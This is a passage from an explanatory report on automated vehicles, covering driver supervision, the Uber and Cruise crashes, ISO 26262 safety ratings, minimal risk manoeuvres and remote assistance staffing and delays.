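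Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the drivers had clear instructions about the system's limits, but 21 of 76 (28 percent) still crashed while looking at the object. These drivers had completed the takeover steps of noticing and looking, but Victor and colleagues concluded that they expected the car to deal with the object and did not realise in time that they had to.

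*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) examined how 76 drivers responded in the same kind of test. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not make them respond sooner. Drivers who crashed were later at every stage, from showing surprise to steering and braking, and some hit the object without ever putting their hands on the wheel. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. Hindsight may have influenced some answers, because drivers had to say how far they had trusted the system to avoid the object, but the pattern fits the explanation that Victor and colleagues gave.

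Participants on a test track may have assumed that the researchers would not let them hit anything dangerous, and a driver might reasonably run over a garbage bag. These doubts make it harder to estimate how often such crashes would happen in traffic, but they do less to weaken the finding that a driver can look straight at a hazard without intervening.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had Uber's experimental automated driving system and a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and cameras.

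| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registers an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
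| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

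The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). Its sensors had detected her in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object.

Uber had designed the system to wait one second in an emergency before braking hard, because false alarms could otherwise cause violent, unnecessary braking. The pause also gave the safety driver time to take over, but the system did not alert her when the pause began. If the system's maximum braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, it was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

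The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was engaged. Uber and Volvo said the two sets of radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. The simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but in closed-course tests by a British research organisation, the standard Volvo also either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

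The safety driver's phone had been streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Drivers in Gold's experiment took about that long to react to an alarm, but the safety driver received no useful alarm.

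The board gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

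The NTSB acknowledged that streaming a programme is more deliberate than the fading attention in vigilance studies, but it also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. The safety driver had completed the same route 73 times with the system engaged, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. A few months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car, partly so that it could run more cars. A second employee might have been watching the road or noticed that the driver was using a phone.

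### Monitoring the monitor

The main remedy for inattention is for the car to monitor the driver. Older systems detect small forces on the steering wheel, and newer ones use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. If the driver looks away for too long, the car gives warnings and may eventually switch off the automation or stop. Since July 2026, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include a distraction warning. At motorway speeds, it must respond when the driver looks away from the road for about 3.5 seconds, in which time a car at 120 km/h travels about 117 metres.

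In Tempe, the safety driver looked down 6 seconds before impact, so such a warning would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before impact. By the NTSB's figures, a driver had to brake fully about 2 seconds before impact to stop in time, which would have left her about half a second to respond. The warning might have helped more earlier in the trip, by interrupting her longer glances and making it harder to watch the programme.

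In experiments by Victor and colleagues, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but more than a quarter of drivers still crashed. A camera can measure where drivers are looking, but it can't directly measure whether they understand that they need to brake. Wheel sensors reveal even less, and they can create other problems. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta described forgetting to nudge the wheel until the system beeped and shut off. One user found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally disengaging Autopilot.

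Driver monitoring also needs someone to act on it. Uber's cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the company's phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked recordings of the Tempe driver before the crash. Remote staff who wait at screens for rare problems find it hard to stay alert for the same reason drivers do.

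### Supervised cars and Level 3 cars

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake and change lanes in cities as well as on motorways, but it is a Level 2 system, which relies on the driver to catch its errors. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million American cars to strengthen the attention checks in Autopilot, its more basic system. After further crashes, NHTSA opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update was adequate. That October it began investigating Full Self-Driving after crashes in conditions such as sun glare and fog, including one that killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another investigation, into reports that cars using the system had run red lights or entered oncoming lanes.

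Few Level 3 cars have reached the market. Honda leased about 100 in Japan from 2021, and Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022. The system initially worked at up to 60 km/h, later raised to 95 km/h. China approved two Level 3 models in December 2025, with limits of 50 and 80 km/h. German press reports in January 2026 said Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because of high costs and low demand.

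The low speed limits make the handover easier. At 60 km/h, a car covers 167 metres in 10 seconds, which is within the 180-metre range of the long-range radar on Uber's 2018 test car. At 120 km/h, it covers 333 metres. A Level 3 system for fast motorways therefore has to either detect problems much further away or handle more of them without the driver, and a system that can handle more of them without the driver is already close to Level 4.

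### Does the driver have to go?

This research supports removing the driver altogether only if whatever takes the driver's place does better. In the Volvo experiments, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided an object that the automation was not going to avoid, and the other 21 hit it. Without drivers, all 76 cars would have hit it.

If a supervised system makes *e* dangerous errors per million miles, and its supervisor catches a share *c* of them but creates *h* new dangers, for instance by swerving during a clumsy takeover, then *e*(1 − *c*) + *h* dangers remain. Removing the supervisor makes the car safer only if the driverless system and its other safeguards leave fewer. If supervisors caught 72 percent of errors, as in the Volvo tests, and created no new dangers, the driverless system would have to leave fewer than 28 percent of *e*. If they caught only 20 percent, it would have to leave fewer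 than 80 percent of *e*. Nobody has good figures for *c* on public roads, partly because successful interventions rarely enter crash records.

Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either avoid relying on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must stay actively involved. Under the second approach, the person drives and the computer is the backup, as with automatic emergency braking. This suits the abilities of both, since software can monitor constantly for an event that may happen once in several years. But it gives up most of the convenience that people want from automation, and it leaves in place the drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers who cause many crashes.

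When Uber resumed public testing in December 2018, it put two employees in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking switched on and removed the one-second delay before its own system braked, according to the NTSB. It also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and limited the tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

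## How a vehicle without a driver brings itself to a stop

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second employee in each test car, but a company that removes the driver has to build equipment to do what the driver would have done after a failure. The main safety standard for vehicle electronics counts the driver as a form of protection, so carmakers already had a rough measure of how much a driver's response to a failure contributes to safety.

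### What a driver is worth in a safety rating

The standard, ISO 26262, deals with hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. E4 means more than about 10 percent of its operating time.
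- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and reflects how likely the people involved are to avert harm. C1 means that at least 99 percent of drivers would manage it, C2 at least 90 percent, and C3 fewer than that.

Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. As a shortcut, the three digits can be added up. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

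Suppose a fault makes a car's steering pull to the left on a fast road with oncoming traffic. A head-on crash could kill, so the severity is S3. People often drive on such roads, so the exposure is E4. The ASIL then depends only on whether somebody can hold the car in its lane.

| The same fault, S3 and E4 | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle pull, which nearly every driver can correct | C1 | B |
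| Stronger pull, which most drivers can correct | C2 | C |
| Violent pull, which many drivers cannot correct | C3 | D |
| Gentle pull, with nobody at the wheel | C3 | D |

The first and last rows describe the same fault on the same road, but removing the driver raises the requirement by two levels. If 99 in 100 drivers would correct the pull, only one failure in 100 leads to a crash. Without a driver, every failure might lead to a crash, so the steering has to fail 100 times less often to keep crashes as rare as they were with one.

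Removing the driver doesn't always push the rating to C3, because controllability covers everyone involved. A pedestrian may step back, or the driver behind may brake in time. But these people usually have less time and less influence over the car than its own driver would have had. Engineers also can't give the car a good controllability rating for having a backup computer, because the backup is part of the machinery and must itself meet the integrity requirement.

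### Spare parts for a missing driver

The ISO 26262 target at ASIL D is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours for each hazard. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, would take nearly six years to reach that many hours.

Ordinary cars need less equipment partly because the driver's muscles are a backup. If the power steering fails, it can switch off, and the driver turns the wheel with more effort. If the brake booster fails, the driver can press harder on the pedal. A car without a driver needs a second way to steer and brake, a second power supply, a second computer, and sensors with overlapping views. Engineers call such a design fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a fault, at least until the car has stopped.

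ISO 26262 also lets engineers split a demanding requirement between two parts. Two ASIL B parts can together meet an ASIL D requirement, but only if they are sufficiently independent of each other.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why independence matters. Suppose a car has two braking systems, each of which fails once per 100,000 hours, and it needs 10 seconds to stop after one fails. If the failures are independent, the second system will fail during one of those stops about once in 1.8 trillion hours. Now suppose 1 percent of failures have a cause that disables both systems at once, such as water in a shared connector. Both systems would then fail together once per 10 million hours, which is about 180,000 times as often and ten times the ASIL D limit. Finding and fixing the shared connector would help much more than making each system slightly more reliable.

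Installing two of every component can therefore give less protection than it seems to. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, draw on experience in the nuclear industry, where adding identical components was not enough to make vital safety systems extremely reliable. Operators also needed different designs, for example among their emergency diesel generators. In a car, that could mean pairing cameras with radar, or having two differently written programs check each other.

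Some accidents happen even though no part has failed. The sensors in Uber's car were detecting Elaine Herzberg, but its software repeatedly misclassified her, and a second computer running the same program would probably have made the same mistake. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these cases as "functional insufficiencies", in which the system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. Developers following the standard look for conditions that expose such weaknesses, then improve the system or restrict where it operates. This is harder than adding a spare part because they have to find the weakness first, and there are many rare situations that nobody has listed.

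### Choosing where to stop

Kröger and Brettin list possible triggers for a minimal risk manoeuvre in privately owned automated cars, but they do not claim the list is complete.

| Group | Triggers listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Driving failures inside the design domain | 17 | Hardware fault, power failure, lost radio link, flash ice, an object on the road |
| Limits of the design domain | 4 | Leaving the domain when no driver takes over, unreliable sensor information |
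| Unexpected, or not considered in the design | 6 | Temporary rules, a combination of events that nobody imagined, passengers misbehaving |

Only three of the 27 triggers are clearly breakdowns of the car's equipment: a hardware fault, a software error and a power failure. Backup parts help most with those three. Nine others concern the weather, the road or other traffic. The list does not include how often each trigger occurs, so hardware faults could still account for many stops.

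Whatever the trigger, the car must stop in its lane, pull onto the shoulder, or continue to somewhere safer, such as a car park or the next exit. Stopping in the lane is the quickest option and demands the least of a damaged car. UN Regulation 157 calls for braking at no more than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre. At that rate, a car travelling at 120 km/h stops in 8.3 seconds and 139 metres. Reaching the shoulder from the middle lane takes longer, and the car must still be able to steer and detect what is beside it.

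Cruise (2024), then General Motors' robotaxi company, included a scale of five "degraded states" in a filing with its California regulator. The scale linked what a car could still do to where it would stop.

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault that needs servicing | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip under stricter limits, then returns to base |
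| 3 | Fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The worse a car's fault was, the fewer places it could stop. A car with a minor problem could drive itself to a garage, while one that had lost its main driving system might stop in the middle of a busy road.

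A Level 3 car may be able to perform the same manoeuvre but, unlike a Level 4 car, need not guarantee it. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) explains that a Level 3 car might, for example, pull over only when there is a clear shoulder beside it. In four studies of these manoeuvres, Karakaya found that people often preferred a different manoeuvre from the one the car performed, and that this was the main reason drivers intervened. An intervention may be a mistake, since the driver may not have checked the next lane, but it can also correct a poor choice by the car. In a driverless car, the automated choice stands unless the vehicle's own systems or someone outside changes it.

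The manoeuvre also depends on equipment that may be failing. Some designs assign it to a dedicated system, separate from the one that normally drives. Brettin and colleagues argue that such a system still needs to perceive its surroundings and estimate the risk. In their view, a car that only brakes in a straight line has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to reach a minimal risk condition.

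### Leaving the stopped state

A stopped car switches on its hazard lights and waits. Kröger and Brettin examined European, German, Swiss and American rules and the main technical standards, and found no detailed specification of how the car should then leave the stopped state.

The European Union's rules let a fully automated vehicle move off again only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. A 2024 ISO standard requires human involvement every time. In Germany, a remote supervisor reviews the manoeuvres that the car proposes. None of these rules explains in detail how to judge whether rejoining traffic is safe. Kröger and Brettin found no guidance for cases where the cause cannot be removed and the car has to leave the road some other way. There is also a gap for partial faults, such as the loss of one of a car's two power supplies,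 after which the car can still drive but one more failure could disable it.

If a car has stopped in a motorway lane, there is a strong case for moving it to the shoulder or back into traffic, but moving it can also make matters worse. A damaged car might swerve into a faster lane, or the remote connection might drop halfway through. Drivers who have been steering around the stationary car may not expect it to set off. On a hard shoulder there is more time to decide, and even a car that works perfectly may be safer staying there than accelerating from a standstill into fast traffic.

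Kröger and Brettin explored such choices in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants. For each of five of the triggers, they drew a tree of yes-or-no questions. In most branches the car could stop safely, but in some it would have kept driving in violation of traffic rules or outside the conditions it was designed for. The exercise is useful for finding gaps in the rules, but it cannot show how often any branch would occur on real roads.

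### The Cruise crash

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her roughly 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise later released two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company dealt with regulators, and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video. The timeline below comes mainly from Exponent's report, with some details from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which took them from the two reports.

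| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the next one |
| −4.7 | She pauses there, facing oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the point of impact |
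| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and records a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, with her trapped underneath |
| 3.8 | Its traction control detects a slipping wheel |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

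Exponent found no fault in the hardware or software that could have contributed. The car moved again because its software had the woman's position wrong. The software inferred which side of the car a collision had affected from where it had been tracking objects just before the impact. At that moment the lidar detected only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car rather than in front of it.

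The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed in place after a frontal collision with a pedestrian. After a side impact, it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position and drove on to find a better one. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was despite the first mistake.

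The pull-over could have continued for up to 100 feet, according to Quinn Emanuel. It ended sooner because the pedestrian's body was interfering with the wheels, and the car treated this as a mechanical problem. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. Cruise's remote staff connected only after the pull-over had begun.

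#### Would a driver have done better?

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It allowed 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for a driver to respond to an expected hazard, and she landed in the lane only 0.78 seconds before the impact. The robotaxi could have narrowly avoided her if it had issued a brake command the moment she landed, but it issued the command about half a second later.

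Koopman is more critical of how the robotaxi drove just before that. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down or take other care when a pedestrian is in a crosswalk. The car then tracked her until she was standing in the path of the Nissan, but its software did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. In Koopman's view, a careful system would have treated these events as signs of danger and braked earlier.

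Exponent and Koopman agree that an alert driver would have felt the impact and found out what had happened before driving on. A human at the wheel does not guarantee a decent response, since the Nissan's driver fled the scene. But somebody sitting in the robotaxi would have had information that its collision software lacked. They would have seen a person thrown into their path, felt the car go over something and wondered where she was.

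Koopman says the car should at least have waited for a remote employee to approve any further movement. According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023 and said the updated software would have kept the car stationary. The update corrects one dangerous response, but the broader weakness was that the software lost track of a person it had been following for more than half a minute.

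Cruise also handled the aftermath badly. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Cruise planned to show officials a video without explaining it, but connection problems may have prevented those at three of the meetings from seeing it properly, and nobody pointed out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to mislead them. Its investigators interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors but none of the regulators.

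### When stopping helps and when it hurts

Tandon and colleagues argue that developers have focused too much on the risk to the automated vehicle itself. A stopped car is unlikely to hit anything, but it is safe for other road users only if they can cope with an obstacle. They describe a storm in Austin in 2024 when several driverless cars pulled over because of the weather. The cars partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp, and made it harder for other drivers to see ahead. A stopped car can also do harm without a collision, for instance by delaying an ambulance, and the problem grows when a whole fleet stops at once.

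Their evidence comes from publicly reported incidents, one of which involved a delivery robot rather than a car. It shows that stopping can cause harm, but not how often. Like human drivers' crash records, it leaves out successes, because nobody reports a stop that prevented a crash.

The case for stopping is strongest when the car can no longer detect what is ahead or control its direction. At 50 km/h, a car whose front sensors have failed travels 14 metres every second and could hit a pedestrian it cannot detect. Tandon and colleagues agree that a car should stop as soon as possible after a mechanical failure or a loss of sensor quality. They object to stopping as a general response to uncertainty, such as when a car cannot interpret a worker's hand signals. In that case, its brakes, steering and sensors all work, and a human driver would usually find a way to keep moving.

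In the Cruise crash, the car had already stopped, and the harm came when it moved again to find a place where it would be less in the way. Some engineers want cars to clear the lane quickly, while others want them to stay put after a collision. The crash doesn't clearly support either position. Both are reasonable, but a single rule can't satisfy both.

The danger a stopped car poses depends heavily on where it stops. A driver who takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes hard at 8 m/s² needs about 136 metres to stop from 120 km/h but only 30 metres from 40 km/h. A car standing just beyond a bend may therefore be a nuisance on a city street but a deadly obstacle on a motorway. Traffic matters too, because a lane that is nearly empty at 3 am may carry a vehicle every two seconds at 8 am.

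Whether a stopped car should stay where it is or move to a safe place can depend on how long it would be stopped there. If *r* is the chance per minute that someone hits the stopped car, and *c* is the chance of a crash while moving it, staying is safer only if the stop lasts less than *c*/*r* minutes. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Situation | Risk per minute of staying (*r*) | Risk of moving (*c*) | Staying is safer for up to |
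|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane, car working well | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 minutes |
| Motorway lane, front sensors dead | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | More than 8 hours |
| Quiet street, car working well | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Nearly 17 hours |

The car can rarely predict how long it will have to wait, because that depends on when help arrives. It may therefore stop in a place that is acceptable for two minutes and remain there for forty. The formula also leaves out delays to other people, which are a reason to move sooner.

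Even a low risk per stop adds up if stops are common. If a fleet that drives 6 million miles a week stopped in a traffic lane once every 10,000 miles, for 10 minutes each time, it would block lanes for 100 hours a week. Halving the number of stops or their length would cut that to 50 hours. Kröger and Brettin cite a proposal to judge minimal risk conditions by how often they occur, how risky the vehicle's position is and how easily the situation can be resolved.

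They also suggest keeping a car off roads where it could not stop at an acceptable risk, even if it can drive them competently. Brettin and colleagues would apply a similar limit whether the ADS or a remote operator is in charge. Such a rule could exclude a long bridge without a shoulder, even if the car had crossed it thousands of times without trouble.

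## How remote staff help driverless vehicles

A stopped driverless car often stays put until someone outside it works out what is wrong. That person usually sits at a desk in another city and may spend only a few seconds on the problem before turning to another car. The fullest public account of this work comes from seven companies that answered questions from US Senator Edward Markey in early 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published their letters in one file, which opens with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

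### One request from start to finish

Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a removal van blocking a narrow street. The van's hazard lights are on, its driver is out of sight, and the only way past is through the oncoming lane. The car's software can't determine whether the van is about to leave, so it sends a request for help. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. The software may send a request even when it could continue confidently without an answer.

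Waymo's system passes the request to an available agent certified for that type of task. The simplest tasks include checking whether anyone is in the car or whether the cabin is clean. For the van, the agent looks at the camera feeds and either answers a question about the scene or suggests a path around the obstacle. The ADS stays in control while it waits, and if the van drives off, the answer no longer matters. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies.

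If the agent suggests a path, the software compares it with what the sensors detect and can accept, delay or reject it. Waymo's letter describes a video in which a car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path. When the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the agent suggested rejoining the road, and the car did so. After helping a car, the agent returns to a pool to wait for a request from another.

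Waymo says an answer arrives within "a matter of seconds" on average. Little of that is network delay, which is typically about 0.3 seconds for a round trip between a car and an American centre, and 0.5 seconds for a centre abroad. Most of the remaining time is spent finding an agent and waiting for that person to look at the scene and decide.

Other companies arrange the exchange differently. A Motional car in an unusual pick-up area stops, then sends the agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get past a blockage. May Mobility's agents can approve manoeuvres outside a vehicle's pre-approved driving behaviour. Their approval gives the software permission as well as information, so a mistaken approval can remove a safety restriction.

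### Advising, driving and watching

Shi and colleagues divide a remote operator's work into sensing, planning and acting. An agent who identifies an object helps with sensing, and one who approves a path helps with planning, but the vehicle still drives itself. A remote driver also takes over the acting. In a third arrangement, continuous monitoring, a person watches one or more vehicles for trouble.

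| | Remote assistance | Remote driving | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers and brakes | ADS | Remote person | ADS |
| When the person is involved | After a request | While in control | All the time |
| If the connection fails | ADS drives on or stops | Vehicle has lost its driver and must stop | ADS drives on with nobody watching |
| Main weakness | Misses errors that trigger no request | Delay and a limited view | Attention fades |

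Waymo's agents do not monitor cars continuously. This spares them a dull task that people do badly, but it also means nobody is watching when the software makes a mistake without detecting it. In the Cruise crash, remote staff connected only after the car had begun to drag the pedestrian. Waymo says its cars alert staff to a collision in about a tenth of a second, but are designed to pull over afterward with or without confirmation from a person. In its letter, the company did not explain how the software would first make sure nobody was trapped underneath.

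Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive a car remotely. They can also give advice, change the route, restart systems or move the car a short way forwards or backwards. Tesla says direct control is a last resort. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). The company says this lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

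Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes under remote control. In July 2025, an operator took over a car that would not move forward, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remotely driven car hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor at the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In May, an operator was helping a car out of a dead-end road in Houston when it went onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, causing minor damage and no injuries.

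Electrek observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports would probably not include successful interventions. Tesla has not disclosed how often its staff take control, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. The incidents do show that a low speed limit makes mistakes less harmful but does not prevent them. A driver in the car might also have missed the stump, but could have got out and walked around the car first.

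Waymo has built a more restricted tool for a car that has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained employee in the United States can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. By February 2026 the company had used this only in training. Practice may differ more in China, where Baidu and WeRide have people drive the cars remotely, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

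### What a delay does

A remote driver sees the road as it was a moment ago, and the car receives each command a moment after the driver gives it. Both delays add to the driver's own reaction time. They also make steering harder, because a driver who turns the wheel and sees no effect may turn it further and then have to correct for both movements when the car responds.

An adviser's delay is much longer because it includes time to think, but the ADS can respond to new hazards in the meantime. The table compares the network delay alone with a complete exchange, assuming an answer takes 5 seconds.

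| Speed of the car | Distance in 0.3 s (0.15 s each way) | Distance in 0.5 s (0.25 s each way) | Distance in 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph (3 km/h) | 0.3 m | 0.4 m | 4.5 m |
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 1.3 m | 2.2 m | 22 m |
| 50 km/h | 4.2 m | 6.9 m | 69 m |
| 120 km/h | 10 m | 17 m | 167 m |

At 10 mph, a car travels about as far in 0.3 seconds as it needs to brake hard to a halt, so a delay that long matters when a remote driver is manoeuvring beside a fence. At motorway speed, a car would reach an object 150 metres ahead before a remote adviser answered a question about it. Waymo accordingly says its requests to remote staff are not meant to help avoid collisions as they develop.

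Delay does more harm to advice that goes out of date quickly. If a remote agent confirms that a bag in the road is empty, that will probably still be true ten seconds later. But advice that a gap in traffic is large enough may be wrong after one second, so the car has to check the gap again before it moves.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) compares one-way delays across the industry, drawing partly on follow-up correspondence with the companies.

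| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Markey's office cites 2019 research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that no research or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. Tesla's delay figure would be the most useful, because its operators can drive vehicles remotely, but the company did not provide one.

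The senator's report also treats the longer delay to the Philippines as a safety risk. Waymo replies that network quality matters more than distance, and points out that its two American sites are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay to its cars. An agent abroad adds 0.2 seconds to an exchange that already takes several seconds, so the delay is a weak argument against overseas advice as long as the car checks the road for itself. The objections about driving licences and foreign data-protection law don't depend on the delay.

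A lost connection is more serious than a slow one. If the connection drops while an agent is helping, Motional's cars are designed to stop safely, and Waymo's are designed to keep driving until they find somewhere to pull over. An Aurora truck might pull off the freeway if nobody answers it. Markey's office argues that such fallbacks show how much the vehicles rely on timely human help, while the companies cite them as evidence that a vehicle can stay safe without that help. A car that can always stop safely may still need human help to finish its trip.

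### About 43 cars for each agent

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent. Around half of its agents were in the Philippines and the rest were in Arizona and Michigan. A senior team that deals with collisions, police and towing was based entirely in those two states. The fleet has since grown, and the staffing may have changed.

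All seven companies declined to disclose how often their staff intervene, but Waymo's other figures can be used to calculate the most time its agents could have spent on each ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 42 million seconds. Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides and driving 4 million miles a week, so its agents could have spent at most 106 seconds per ride on average, or 11 seconds per mile, even if they never paused between requests.

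That rules out a person secretly watching or driving each car, but the staff could still have been helping a lot. If a request takes 20 seconds of an agent's time, they could have handled up to five on every ride. They could equally have handled one every few rides and spent most of their shifts waiting. The cars would be much more autonomous in the second case, but the public figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

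Waymo withheld the number as a trade secret and argued that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of performance because the software resolves most of them itself. May Mobility added that companies measure these things differently, so comparisons could be misleading. These are fair objections to counting requests, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. That share would exclude requests the software resolved itself, and none of the companies disclosed it either.

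Motional reports that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 percent now. The company attributes the drop to better lane changing and avoidance. If all other requests stayed as frequent as before, the total would have fallen by almost nine-tenths. But the same percentages would also fit an unchanged total in which other requests had become nine times as common.

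Staffing for an average day also works only if cars need help at different times. With 70 agents for 3,000 cars, a queue forms when more than about 2 percent of the fleet needs help at once, as can happen in a blackout. Zoox says it tracks its agents' workload in real time and can add staff or take robotaxis out of service if the workload gets too high.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. A vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

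1. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane next to it.
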